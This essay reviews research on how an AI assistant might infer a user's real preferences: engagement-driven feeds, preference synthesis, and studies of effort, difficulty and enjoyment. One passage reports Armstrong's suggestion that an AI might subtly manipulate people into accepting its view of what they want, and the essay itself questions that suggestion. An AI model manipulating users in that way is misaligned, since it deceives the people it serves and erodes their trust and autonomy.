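| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Same lesson spread thin | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Ruth plays five rounds of each altered version. One version more than doubles her benefit and the others reduce it, but a company that only counts rounds can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the version people use most is not the one that benefits them most, then the most-used version is either harder to put down, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less each time. They assume that the company wants only to benefit its users. The harm comes from mistaking long sessions for a sign of happy users, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to prevent it.

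If the company kept making the original game harder to put down, her rounds would rise from two to six as p rose to 0.8, where her net benefit would be zero. If p rose any further, she would delete the game, and the company would lose its keenest user without warning. But some pull can be worth having. If the cheerful noise at the end of a round also makes the game more fun, so that v is 3 + 2p, her benefit is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 rather than 4.

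The model shows what could happen, not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier, which is consistent with the model. The model also counts only the reflective side's preferences as real, which is easy to accept in the case of crisps but less obvious for a tired parent whose reflective side would never allow her any fun.

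### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter users' behavior with their stated preferences on real tweets. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet or linger, but users could switch to a plain list of recent tweets from the accounts they followed. The researchers asked users what they thought of the tweets in each.

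The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel, what emotions its author expressed, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

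Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. Yet participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Those political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Overall, the algorithm's feed contained more hostility towards people's political opponents, and reading its tweets left people feeling worse about those opponents.

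Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated best out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's feed, this one had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, and more happiness. But it was less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets from the other side were rarer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side.

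Some improvement was likely because the same people chose the tweets and reported how those tweets made them feel. The language model GPT-4 judged the tweets similarly, which supports the findings about the tweets' content more than those about people's feelings. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a feed built from everything on Twitter could look quite different. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

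Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences showed people more of their own political side, and suggest that people may favour that side partly on purpose. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less of their own racial or religious group, which suggests that favouring those groups may be more of an impulse that goes away with a moment's thought.

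### Which source should win

The argument for relying on choices is that people give something up to make them. Ruth loses sleep to play the game, but she can say she wants a challenge without giving up anything. In the lottery experiment, people's earlier choices also predicted their new ones better than their written instructions did. The best reply is that predicting a choice doesn't justify it, since a method that learned only people's bad habits could predict very well.

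The argument for favoring words is that people can use them to object. If an assistant lets Ruth's habits overrule her instructions, she can change what it does only by changing her habits, which may be what she wanted help with. But people don't always think carefully before they speak. In PRISM, the qualities people said they valued were only weakly related to how they scored answers. Following Ruth's words can also mean applying instructions she gave while rested on Sunday morning when she is exhausted on Tuesday night, and it isn't obvious that her earlier self has the right to decide.

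Perhaps an assistant should work out what the person would want on reflection, rather than always favour their words or their choices. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, has proposed a way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring but people supply the assumptions.

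Armstrong starts from partial preferences, the comparisons people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather speak than write." Others concern the kind of person someone wants to be, or which of their own preferences should count for more. The AI would extend these comparisons to new situations and combine them into a single utility function, correcting for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it will make them happy and respected, the AI would record that they want happiness and respect.

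The weights are hard to set. Suppose ease favours the game by 1 unit and pride favours the conversation by 0.7, but Ruth also wants ease to matter less in how she spends her evenings. If that wish halves the weight on ease, the conversation wins by 0.7 to 0.5, but if it reduces the weight by only a tenth, the game wins by 0.9 to 0.7. Ruth has probably never thought about how large the reduction should be, and there may be no fact about her that settles it. Critics also doubted that anyone knows how to extend partial preferences to unfamiliar cases, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

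Armstrong's best reply is that even a rough version would avoid disasters. An AI that ended all human contact to spare people pain would obviously violate most people's partial preferences, and a capable AI could recognise that. This is a reasonable defence of the plan for its original purpose of making very powerful AI safe, but it helps less with Ruth's evening, where none of the options is a disaster. Armstrong also expected people to resist being told by a machine what they really want, and thought it might be worth having the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting its answer, if this were safe enough. A commenter objected that anyone who found out would trust the AI less, and Ruth would surely be justified in trusting it less.

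Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes change those values without becoming better informed, so even informed preferences can leave an assistant with several rankings and no way to choose between them. *Constructive Alignment* describes a similar problem, that people have preferences at several levels and it is unclear which level has authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead design an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and treat preferences as information for that job. Such an assistant would admit when it was unsure what Ruth wanted. It would give her values priority over a passing request, and help her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. They accept that learning a reward function is fine for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people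 will trade one value against another.

This is a better account of how an assistant should behave than "maximise her utility", but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide what makes a good assistant, and people will disagree. The assistant also still has to learn each user's preferences. Even a human tutor who fully accepted these standards would have to guess whether Ruth meant it when she asked for a challenge.

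It seems best for an everyday assistant to give more weight to Ruth's choices when predicting what she will do, but to follow her words when deciding what to do itself, unless that would cause harm. When the two conflict, the assistant can tell her, for example, "You asked for harder exercises, but you've skipped the last four." Ruth may not have noticed the conflict, and telling her lets her correct any misunderstanding.

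### Regret, commitments and later ratings

Other evidence can show whether a person's words or choices are misleading, and the simplest way to get it is to ask afterwards how they feel about what they did. If Ruth's brother is usually glad on the days he ran and sorry on the days he stayed at home, his choices are probably misleading. If he comes back from most runs wishing he hadn't gone, his answers at breakfast are more likely to be misleading. But he may run only on days when he already feels well, so a fair test would have the friend ring his doorbell on days picked at random.

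Companies get far fewer ratings than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using ratings to learn when clicks are reliable, rather than to replace them. A company could ask for a rating after a small share of sessions. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session, long sessions are a reasonable sign of benefit. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using.

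Regret can be measured too. If Ruth wanted to play two rounds and played five, then in the model p/(1 − p) is 3, so p is 0.75. But minimising regret would be a poor goal, because she would have none if she never opened the app.

Commitments are useful because they are choices about future choices. Someone who switches on a break reminder is asking for help with their later behaviour, and if they usually leave when it appears, they were probably staying out of impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a company should worry if more people switch on reminders as it makes its product more engaging. It should also watch how many people come back, since longer sessions from fewer users can mean the rest have given up. But commitments are biased too, because people make them when they feel determined. Ruth's brother might happily put down a €50 deposit on a running course that he then hates.

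People can also rate the options themselves. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) uses people's ratings of a service as evidence of qualities that researchers cannot measure directly, and includes those qualities in the choice model. An assistant could ask Ruth how hard an exercise felt as well as whether she was glad she did it. With both answers, it could tell whether she disliked an exercise because it was too hard or because it was dull.

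## How satisfaction changes with difficulty

If Ruth rated every exercise for how hard it was and how glad she was to have done it, an assistant could plot her satisfaction against difficulty. The curve should slope downwards if people dislike effort, and upwards if they are proudest of what was hard. Many psychologists expect it to rise and then fall, forming an inverted U.

Few studies measure satisfaction itself. Most measure something close to it, such as how frustrated people felt, whether they liked a game, or how long they kept playing, and these measures do not always agree.

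### How unpleasant effort is

In 2010 Wouter Kool and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks had simple questions about numbers, but one switched between two kinds of question much more often, which takes more concentration. Over time, people tended to choose the other deck. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes a later experiment in which people were willing to accept pain to avoid mental effort.

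These choices show that people avoid effort, but not how effort feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks and rated them on the same questionnaire. When one task took 10 points more mental effort than another on a 100-point scale, people rated it about 8.5 points more frustrating. There was no clear sign that very low effort was also unpleasant, as an inverted U would suggest. Of the 15 features of people and tasks tested, only the continent affected the link between effort and frustration, which was weaker in Asia. But average frustration was only about 35 out of 100, so most of these tasks were not very frustrating.

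*Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026) objects that the questionnaire's effort item really measures how difficult a task is. This is a serious problem because failing is frustrating in itself, so a task that people kept failing could score high on both effort and frustration even if they enjoyed thinking hard. Grund and colleagues add that the tasks may not have included any thinking that people started on their own. David and colleagues had considered a similar concern and found that the link between effort and frustration was no weaker in tasks that gave people more control or feedback. That is only indirect evidence, since even a participant with plenty of control is doing a task that somebody else chose.

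*Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task requires, which was associated with bad feelings, from the effort a person chooses to give it, which was associated with good ones. *Mental effort and discomfort* tracked people through a demanding memory task and found a correlation of 0.46 between changes in effort and changes in discomfort. As the task went on, people tended to report less effort but more discomfort, and only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to do it again. If an assistant asked Ruth only how hard she had worked, it might learn little about whether she wanted another exercise like it.

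### Why people value what they worked for

In 2018 Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola used the term "effort paradox" to describe how people avoid effort but also seem to value it. The best-known example is the IKEA effect, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described in 2012. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered 63% more for it than people who saw the same box ready-made. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish building something or took it apart afterward.

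One explanation is that people justify their effort afterwards by concluding that the unpleasant work must have been worth doing. Effort could then feel bad at the time and still raise satisfaction later, which would largely resolve the paradox. But someone who works hard and fails has just as much effort to justify, so this does not easily explain why unfinished work lost its extra value. A feeling of success probably matters too.

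People may also learn to like effort because it has paid off before. In one experiment that David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run along an alley five times to get a reward, and five others had to run along it once. The first group then worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever. This shows that reward can change how hard an animal works, but nobody knows whether the rats minded the work any less.

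David and colleagues prefer a simpler account, in which people enjoy chess "despite the effort, not because of it". A chess player values winning and feeling competent more than she dislikes the effort. On this view, she would enjoy chess even more if she could get the same rewards with less thinking. But some rewards depend on the work, such as the pride Ruth would take in writing her own letter. Bijleveld himself told Radboud University, where he works, that working hard on something makes it more meaningful.

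### Pride and the chance of success

In 1957 the psychologist John Atkinson turned this kind of pride into a formula. As Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, present it, the strength of a person's motivation to attempt something is

motivation = M × P × (1 − P)

M is how much the person cares about succeeding in general, and P is the chance of success. The last term is the value of succeeding, which Atkinson assumed to be higher when success is less likely. If M is 1, motivation is 0.09 at a 90% chance of success, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 10%. Someone who cares twice as much is twice as motivated, but their motivation still peaks at 50%.

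Atkinson also thought that people fear failure, and that failing at something easy is the most embarrassing. His full model replaces M with the hope of success minus the fear of failure. If the fear is stronger, the result is negative and the curve turns upside down, so an even chance becomes the worst option. Such a person would rather do something very easy, where they probably won't fail, or something nearly impossible, where failing wouldn't embarrass them. So even under Atkinson's own theory, an app that gave everyone a 50% chance of success would give some users the worst difficulty for them.

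The peak at 50% also depends on the assumption that pride rises in a straight line as success becomes less likely. If pride rose with the square of the chance of failure, the formula would be P × (1 − P)², which peaks at a 33% chance of success. The cost of effort could move the peak the other way. Suppose harder exercises also take more work, and this costs Ruth 0.4 × (1 − P). With M at 1, what remains is

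P × (1 − P) − 0.4 × (1 − P) = (1 − P) × (P − 0.4)

which is highest at a 70% chance of success. People could therefore dislike effort, take pride in difficulty, and still be best off somewhere in between, though nothing in the theory says where.

Kurt Lewin and his students, who began publishing on the subject around 1930, studied what they called the level of aspiration, the result a person aims for on the next attempt. In its simplest form, their idea was that

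satisfaction = result − target

If Ruth hopes to keep up a conversation for ten minutes and manages eight, she is two minutes short. If she had hoped for five, she would have been three minutes ahead. An assistant could exploit this by persuading her to expect very little, but people usually raise their targets after a success, so the benefit would not last long.

Deterding and colleagues propose a related idea, that people enjoy reducing their uncertainty faster than they expected to. They point out that if people simply enjoyed doing well, they should prefer tasks at which they are certain to succeed. They offer their theory as an explanation for the appeal of both "idle" games, which have no apparent challenge, and "Soulslike" games, in which even skilled players fail repeatedly. They argue that both kinds of game regularly let players do better than expected. The worry is that almost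 any popular game has moments like that, so the theory needs to predict which games people will not enjoy.

### Flow

Flow is a state of complete absorption in an activity. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who introduced the idea, held that people are most likely to reach it when the challenge matches their skill. He later wrote that people enjoy experiences near a "50/50 balance" of the two. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* that he never said what the 50 and 50 refer to. Game designers often take the phrase to mean that players should win half the time, but it could also refer to the odds as the player sees them. Later versions of the theory add that challenge and skill must both be high, so a beginner doing beginners' exercises would not meet this condition.

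An earlier meta-analysis that Cutting and colleagues cite found a correlation of about 0.24 between balance and intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. That accounts for only about 6% of the differences in motivation, and even this may be an overestimate, because all 28 studies relied on people's own reports of difficulty, skill or balance. Hardly anyone would call a task "too hard" and also say they enjoyed it more than a well-balanced one, so part of the correlation may come from what the words mean.

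Cutting and colleagues knew of only five studies that had measured balance objectively for each person and measured enjoyment or engagement separately:

- In online chess, enjoyment followed an inverted U.
- Digital games gave the same pattern, but the experimenter decided when to stop the game and ask, which could have biased the result.
- In a large study of an online maths game, people simply played longer when the game was easier.
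- A follow-up to the maths study found an inverted U only among players who had chosen the difficulty themselves.
- Children learning to read were equally engaged whether they succeeded 60% or 80% of the time.

The follow-up result is the most interesting for an assistant because it suggests that people can welcome a level of difficulty when they choose it but not when someone else does.

### Learning progress

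Another theory is that people enjoy learning, and enjoy it more the faster their picture of the world improves. People have nothing left to learn from very easy tasks and can't make sense of very hard ones, so enjoyment should peak in between. Unlike Atkinson's theory, this one predicts that a coin-tossing game would bore Ruth even if she had an even chance of winning, because she could play it for a year without learning anything.

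It also implies that the best difficulty changes as a person improves. Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022), in *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, worked out some consequences in a purely theoretical model. When a task stays the same, the model's learner catches up with it, becomes less motivated and works for shorter periods. Learners in the model who care mainly about improving move to harder tasks sooner than those who care about performing well, and they do worse at first but better in the long run.

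The "85% rule" is about how fast a learner improves, not how much it enjoys the task. Robert Wilson and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a common kind of machine-learning system learns fastest when it gets about 85% of its answers right. Their calculation was for learners that sort things into two categories, where random guessing gets half the answers right. An 85% score on such questions is not comparable with an 85% chance of getting a deposit back from a landlord.

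### Three video games

The largest test of these ideas is *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025), which uses data from three games in which players build levels for one another and vote on them. In Robozzle, players write small programs to steer a spaceship. Trackmania is a racing game, and in Super Mario Maker players run, jump and avoid enemies.

| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty | Measure of enjoyment |
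|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robozzle | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Share of votes that were positive |
| Trackmania | 138,662 | 614,770 | One of four categories, chosen by the level's creator | Number of awards from players |
| Super Mario Maker | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who tried the level and never finished it | Share of players who tried the level and gave it a star |

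With this much data, almost any curvature is statistically significant, so Brändle and colleagues looked at how much better a curve fitted than a straight line. The curve fitted noticeably better in all three games. Players liked levels of intermediate difficulty more than very hard ones and, in Robozzle and Trackmania, more than very easy ones too.

Each measure has a weakness. Robozzle players may call a level "medium" because they enjoyed it, as Brändle and colleagues acknowledge. In Trackmania, a level can collect more awards just because more people played it. Super Mario Maker has the best measure, since it counts actual failures across more than 32 million attempts, but the inverted U fits that game least well. Players' ratings dropped from the very easiest levels to slightly harder ones, rose again for intermediate levels, and then fell at the hard end.

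Brändle and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Players may enjoy succeeding, which would favour the easiest levels whether or not they teach anything. Or they may care whether a level is as hard as they expected. Creators of Super Mario Maker levels give each one a difficulty label, and the average failure rates under the four labels were 15%, 47%, 79% and 92%. But the labels were often misleading, because levels under each one ranged from very easy to very hard. Levels got the best ratings when their real failure rate was close to the average for their label.

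When a level's label suggested a 79% failure rate, players liked the level less if only 50% of them failed. This is hard to reconcile with theories that people most enjoy doing better than expected, which predict that players would like it more. However, players also use the labels to choose levels. Someone who picks an "expert" level presumably wants a hard one, and may be disappointed by an easy one for that reason. The data cannot separate this effect from the effect of surprise.

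The game data do not show that learning is what people enjoyed. Brändle and colleagues had no histories of individual players, so they could not measure anyone's progress. Flow theory and Atkinson's formula also predict an inverted U.

### Guessing numbers and opening tiles

Brändle and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. Participants received $3 for ten minutes whatever they did, and could leave each task as soon as they got bored. The researchers measured enjoyment by how long people stayed.

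In the first experiment, 98 people guessed which number a machine would produce next. Each machine's numbers varied around a fixed average, and the variation ranged from almost none to so much that guessing was hopeless. People had to make at least three guesses before they could move on to a new machine.

The researchers compared them with a simulated learner that tracks each machine's average. Suppose the first number is 10 higher than the learner's estimate. If the machine is known to vary very little (a variance of 0.1), the learner raises its estimate by 9.9 and has almost nothing left to learn. If the machine is known to vary a lot (a variance of 1,000), one number is weak evidence of the average, and the learner raises its estimate by only 0.1. With a variance of 10, it raises its estimate by 5 and keeps making useful corrections for several more rounds. The learner leaves a machine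 when its corrections become too small, so it stays longest with machines of intermediate variance.

People also stayed longest with a machine of intermediate difficulty, the one with a variance of 1. They guessed its number exactly only 17% of the time, well below half. The rate was 28% for the easiest machine and 1% for the hardest.

People also made more guesses when a machine was about as variable as the ones they had already seen, which fits the finding about labels. But the method could have produced some of this pattern by itself, because the researchers estimated each machine's variability from the numbers a person saw before leaving. Estimates from three or four numbers are often far off, so machines that people left early would tend to look more unusual than they were.

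In the second experiment, 44 people opened tiles on a grid to see how many points each one hid. In smooth grids, neighbouring tiles had similar values, so people could predict them more easily than in rough grids. Some grids also had higher values overall, though the points were worth nothing and did not add up to a score. People opened the most tiles in fairly smooth grids, and fewer in rough or very smooth ones. They also opened more when the values were high, which supports the idea that people like the feeling of success even when it is useless.

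The match with learning progress is only approximate. The simulated learner kept improving for longest on grids with a smoothness of 2 or 4, but people opened the most tiles at 8, where the simulation had soon learned nearly everything. The evidence for a drop at the easy end also comes from a single level of smoothness, 16. People may like tasks somewhat easier than those that would teach them the most.

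Staying with a task is also different from being glad of it. After each machine in the first experiment, Brändle and colleagues asked people how much fun they were having, but they left the answers out of their results because people who had just decided to leave might be enjoying the game less than they had at the start. That is fair if the aim is to measure enjoyment during play, but a rating at the end is closer to satisfaction.

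### An opponent that plays to lose

Cutting and colleagues controlled difficulty much more tightly. They built a board game, a little like Go, and an AI opponent that could aim for a particular final score. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance (preregistration). They then assigned each of 311 people to an opponent set to lose by 15 points, draw, or win by 15. After two games, people filled in a questionnaire about enjoyment and could play again for no extra pay.

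| The opponent's aim | Players who won their last game | Average enjoyment score | Players who chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lose by 15 points | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| To draw | 13% | 38.2 | 29% |
| To win by 15 points | 6% | 37.5 | 30% |

None of the differences in enjoyment or in playing again was statistically significant. People who nearly always lost enjoyed the game about as much as people who always won. The result for playing again is less conclusive, because if the true rates were 20% and 30%, a study with about 100 people in each group would miss the difference more often than not.

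Brändle and colleagues cite this study as evidence for learning progress. The opponent adjusted to each player, so players' results barely improved from one game to the next. Under this interpretation, difficulty stopped mattering because nobody felt they were getting better. But Cutting and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They had no comparison group whose results were free to improve, so the study cannot show that blocking improvement removed the effect of difficulty. Difficulty may have had no effect to begin with, or the game may have been so new to people that they enjoyed it at any difficulty. Players whose results did improve enjoyed the game no more than the others.

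*Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023), a second preregistered study, further supports the null result. In it, 309 people played five matches of a similar game. Players recognised the opponent that aimed for a draw as the most balanced, but its games were not consistently the most enjoyable, and balance did not affect how people played. These two experiments assigned difficulty at random, whereas players of the three video games chose their own levels. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, especially given the earlier finding that an inverted U appeared only when people picked the difficulty themselves.

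### Harder goals

The main claim of goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke began to develop in the 1960s, is that people perform better with a challenging but attainable goal than with an easy goal or none. A large body of research in workplaces and laboratories supports this. But effort rises with the demands of a task only while success seems possible and worth the work, as Gendolla (2025) explains in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's hearts worked harder as a mental task went from easy to moderate to hard, but not when it was impossible.

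Goals that raise performance also make satisfaction harder to reach. Suppose Ruth aims to learn 5 phrases a day and learns 6, while her friend aims for 10 and learns 8. The friend learns more Spanish over the week, but by the simple formula for aspiration she falls 2 short of her goal each day, while Ruth exceeds hers by 1.

Zhang, Leng and Shenhav (2023), in *Make or break*, measured effort and feelings together. They analysed 38 people in their first experiment. In each eight-second round, participants named the colours in which words appeared, ignoring what the words said. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer, but only if they reached a target of 5 correct answers in easy rounds or 8 in hard ones. They met the easy target 95% of the time and the hard one 75%. With the harder target, they put in more effort and felt more stressed and less good. A second experiment with 79 people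 also varied the size of the bonus. Bigger bonuses made people feel more stressed but also better, so stress alone is not a reliable sign that someone dislikes a challenge.

Atkinson's formula correctly predicts that people would try harder for the hard target. It gives a motivation of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 for the easy target and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 for the hard one, about four times as much. But people felt worse with the hard target, even though their chance of success was closer to the supposed ideal of 50%. Effort and satisfaction can evidently peak at different levels of difficulty. Still, these were ratings of eight-second rounds in a dull task, and someone who spent a year on a hard goal might look back on it quite differently.

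### What an average says about one person

Suppose half of an app's users rate their satisfaction 8 out of 10 for exercises they fail 10% of the time, 6 for those they fail half the time, and 2 for those they fail 90% of the time. The other half give ratings of 2, 6 and 8. The averages are 5, 6 and 5, which form an inverted U even though no user likes the middle exercises best. An app that chose the difficulty with the highest average would give every user their second choice.

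Real people do not seem to be that divided. When Brändle and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of the 98 people in the guessing game, 76 of the curves bent downwards, and 64 of those peaked within the range of machines on offer. About a third of people therefore showed no inverted U over the range tested. The method also pulls each person's curve towards the group's, which makes people look more alike than they are. In the tile experiment, the curves of 41 of the 44 people peaked within the range, but the statistical model behind that figure was unstable.

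The video game curves are even less informative about any one person, because they describe levels rather than individual players. Half of all players may fail a level that a good player never fails, and good players probably spend more time on hard levels. The failure rate among everyone who tried something is therefore a poor estimate of Ruth's own chance of failing. The votes also came only from people who had chosen to play, and those who hated the game had presumably stopped.

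Medium difficulty is a reasonable starting point for a thousand strangers if they can change it, but for Ruth it is only a first guess. She may prefer it easy, or fear of failing may make an even chance of success the worst thing to offer her. How her satisfaction changes with difficulty may also differ between a Tuesday night and a Sunday morning. She may not be able to say, because people often misjudge what they will enjoy.

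## Estimating one person's preferred difficulty

To find the difficulty that would satisfy Ruth, an assistant has to rely on her own choices, words and ratings. Her choices are the most plentiful, but the standard models for interpreting them assume that people dislike effort, so an assistant using them will conclude that people badly want whatever they work hard for. Because Ruth argued with her landlord for twenty minutes, it would infer that she cared a great deal about the deposit and offer to recover the next one for her. But if she enjoyed arguing in Spanish and would have done it for half the money, the offer would take away the part she liked.

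### How people infer value from effort

People reason about each other in much the same way. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from early childhood we explain other people's actions by assuming that they maximise

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the action

An observer uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from an action to the rewards and costs that would have made it likely. If Ruth's brother cycles across town for bread when there is a bakery downstairs, he probably thinks the other bread is much better. The theory describes how people explain behaviour, so it could be right even if nobody actually maximises utility. A computer model of this reasoning, in a separate paper also called *The naïve utility calculus*, matched people's judgements better than one that inferred only the goal.

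In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, but cookies when the cookies were nearer. Five-year-olds understood that the puppet preferred crackers. In another, one puppet liked crackers best and a second liked both foods equally. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that liked crackers best. An assistant also needs to distinguish preference from ability when Ruth avoids phone calls in Spanish. She may dislike the challenge, or she may not be able to follow the calls yet.

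Even infants seem to infer value from effort. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 24 infants an animated character that jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character then stood between the two targets, with nothing in the way, and approached one of them. Two further experiments, with 56 other infants, used ramps and gaps instead of barriers, so that height or distance alone could not explain the results. Across all three experiments, infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character approached the target it had worked less to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it approached the other. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants apparently expected the character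 to prefer the target it had worked harder to reach.

The refusals put an upper limit on how much the character values each target. If jumping the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 units and the second between 2 and 3. A character that just enjoyed jumping would have had no reason to refuse the higher barriers. In ordinary life, an observer often sees the effort someone made but not what they would have refused. Liu and colleagues also tested only physical effort, and they leave open whether infants weigh mental effort or risk against a target's value too.

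Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that an action can be rewarding in itself, so the same behaviour can have several explanations. They suggest that people start by assuming that the action is a burden and the outcome is the reward, and consider other explanations only when this assumption fails. This default is sensible for errands such as a trip to the bakery, but it will rarely fail in an obvious way, because a large enough reward can explain any amount of effort.

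### When the effort is part of the reward

Suppose a hiker can reach a summit by a trail that takes 4 units of effort, or by a cable car that takes none. He takes the trail 70% of the time. In the logit model with b = 1, the utility gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The trail has scenery that passengers in the cable car miss, so

value of the scenery + 4 × value of a unit of effort = 0.85

There is only one equation for two unknowns, the value he places on scenery and the value he places on effort. If each unit of effort lowers a route's value to him by 0.2, the scenery must be worth 1.65, because 1.65 − 0.8 = 0.85. If the scenery is worth nothing to him, each unit of effort must be worth about 0.21. Watching him choose between the same two routes for another year would make the 0.85 more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.

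A third route would help show whether he likes effort or treats it as a cost. Suppose an easier path has the same scenery as the trail and takes 2 units of effort. If effort is a cost, the path is worth 1.65 − 0.4 = 1.25 to him, which is 0.4 more than the trail. If he likes effort, the path is worth about 0.42, half as much as the trail. The table also includes a cable car that passes the same scenery.

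| Choice | If effort costs 0.2 a unit | If effort is worth 0.21 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| The trail over the original cable car | 70% | 70% |
| The easier path over the trail | 60% | 40% |
| A cable car with the same scenery over the trail | 69% | 30% |

Offering him the easier path reveals his preference slowly. If he takes it six times out of ten, the odds that he prefers less effort rise by a factor of only 1.5² = 2.25. The scenic cable car differs from the trail by 4 units of effort instead of 2, and if he took it seven times out of ten, the odds would rise by a factor of about 30. So an assistant would learn faster by offering Ruth exercises that differ a lot in effort and very little in anything else.

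To find how much effort the hiker likes best, the observer still needs harder trails and a formula in which the value of effort can rise and then fall. If every unit of effort were worth 0.21, the hiker would like a trail of effort 40 ten times as much as one of effort 4, which is absurd.

Effort is also different from difficulty. The trail is tiring, but hardly anyone fails to reach the top. To learn about preferred difficulty, the observer needs options that take about the same work but differ in the chance of failing, such as two ten-minute quizzes, one that Ruth would nearly always pass and one that she would pass half the time.

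### Choices between easier and harder tasks

In *Social Contagion of Challenge-Seeking Behavior*, Ogulmus, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave people choices of roughly this kind. Participants saw pairs of maths problems, each shown only as the percentage of people who had supposedly solved it in an earlier test, and picked the one they would rather solve. The researchers told them they would have to solve five of their picks at the end, and paid them the same whatever they picked. Across five online experiments with 310 people in total, participants initially chose the harder problem in only 12% to 30% of pairs.

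People varied widely around that average. In the preregistered fifth experiment, they chose the harder problem 19% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If everyone had the same 19% chance, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 6.5 points over 36 choices, since √(0.19 × 0.81 / 36) = 0.065. A few minutes of choices can therefore distinguish someone who almost never picks the harder problem from someone who often does. After the analysis accounted for their general avoidance of hard problems, participants also tended to prefer problems that about half of people had solved, a faint sign of the inverted U.

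Ogulmus and colleagues then showed each participant the choices of two computer programs, which were presented as other people. One program picked the harder problem in 16 of 18 pairs, and the other picked the easier problem just as often. In the fifth experiment, participants chose the harder problem 19% of the time at the start, 26% after watching the first program, and 19% after watching the second. Across all five experiments, the rise after watching the first program was small, at 0.30 standard deviations of the individual changes.

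Coming to see harder problems as easier probably does not explain why people chose them. In the fourth experiment, people's difficulty ratings and their confidence in solving the problems did not change detectably. The analysis left out about a third of the participants, mostly because they could not predict what the two "people" would pick or doubted that those "people" were real. The effect was similar among the doubters.

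An app that shows Ruth what other learners are doing may therefore change the choices it learns from. It is also unclear whether people chose closer to their preferred difficulty before or after watching someone else. Seeing somebody pick hard problems might have reminded them that such problems can be fun, or made them feel that they ought to want hard problems. The researchers did not analyse how satisfied people were with the problems they solved. The percentages also described how often other people succeeded, and a problem that 40% of them solved could be easy for an engineer.

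### What people say about difficulty

What people say about a particular task can predict their choices well. In Burbidge and Oyserman's *Identity-based motivation is context-dependent (state-like) and trait-like* (2025), 216 students said how much they would like word puzzles that most people cannot solve, then put together a set of ten puzzles. They included 3.8 hard ones on average, and the number they included correlated at 0.69 with how much they said they would like them. But they did both in one sitting, so some may just have wanted to be consistent.

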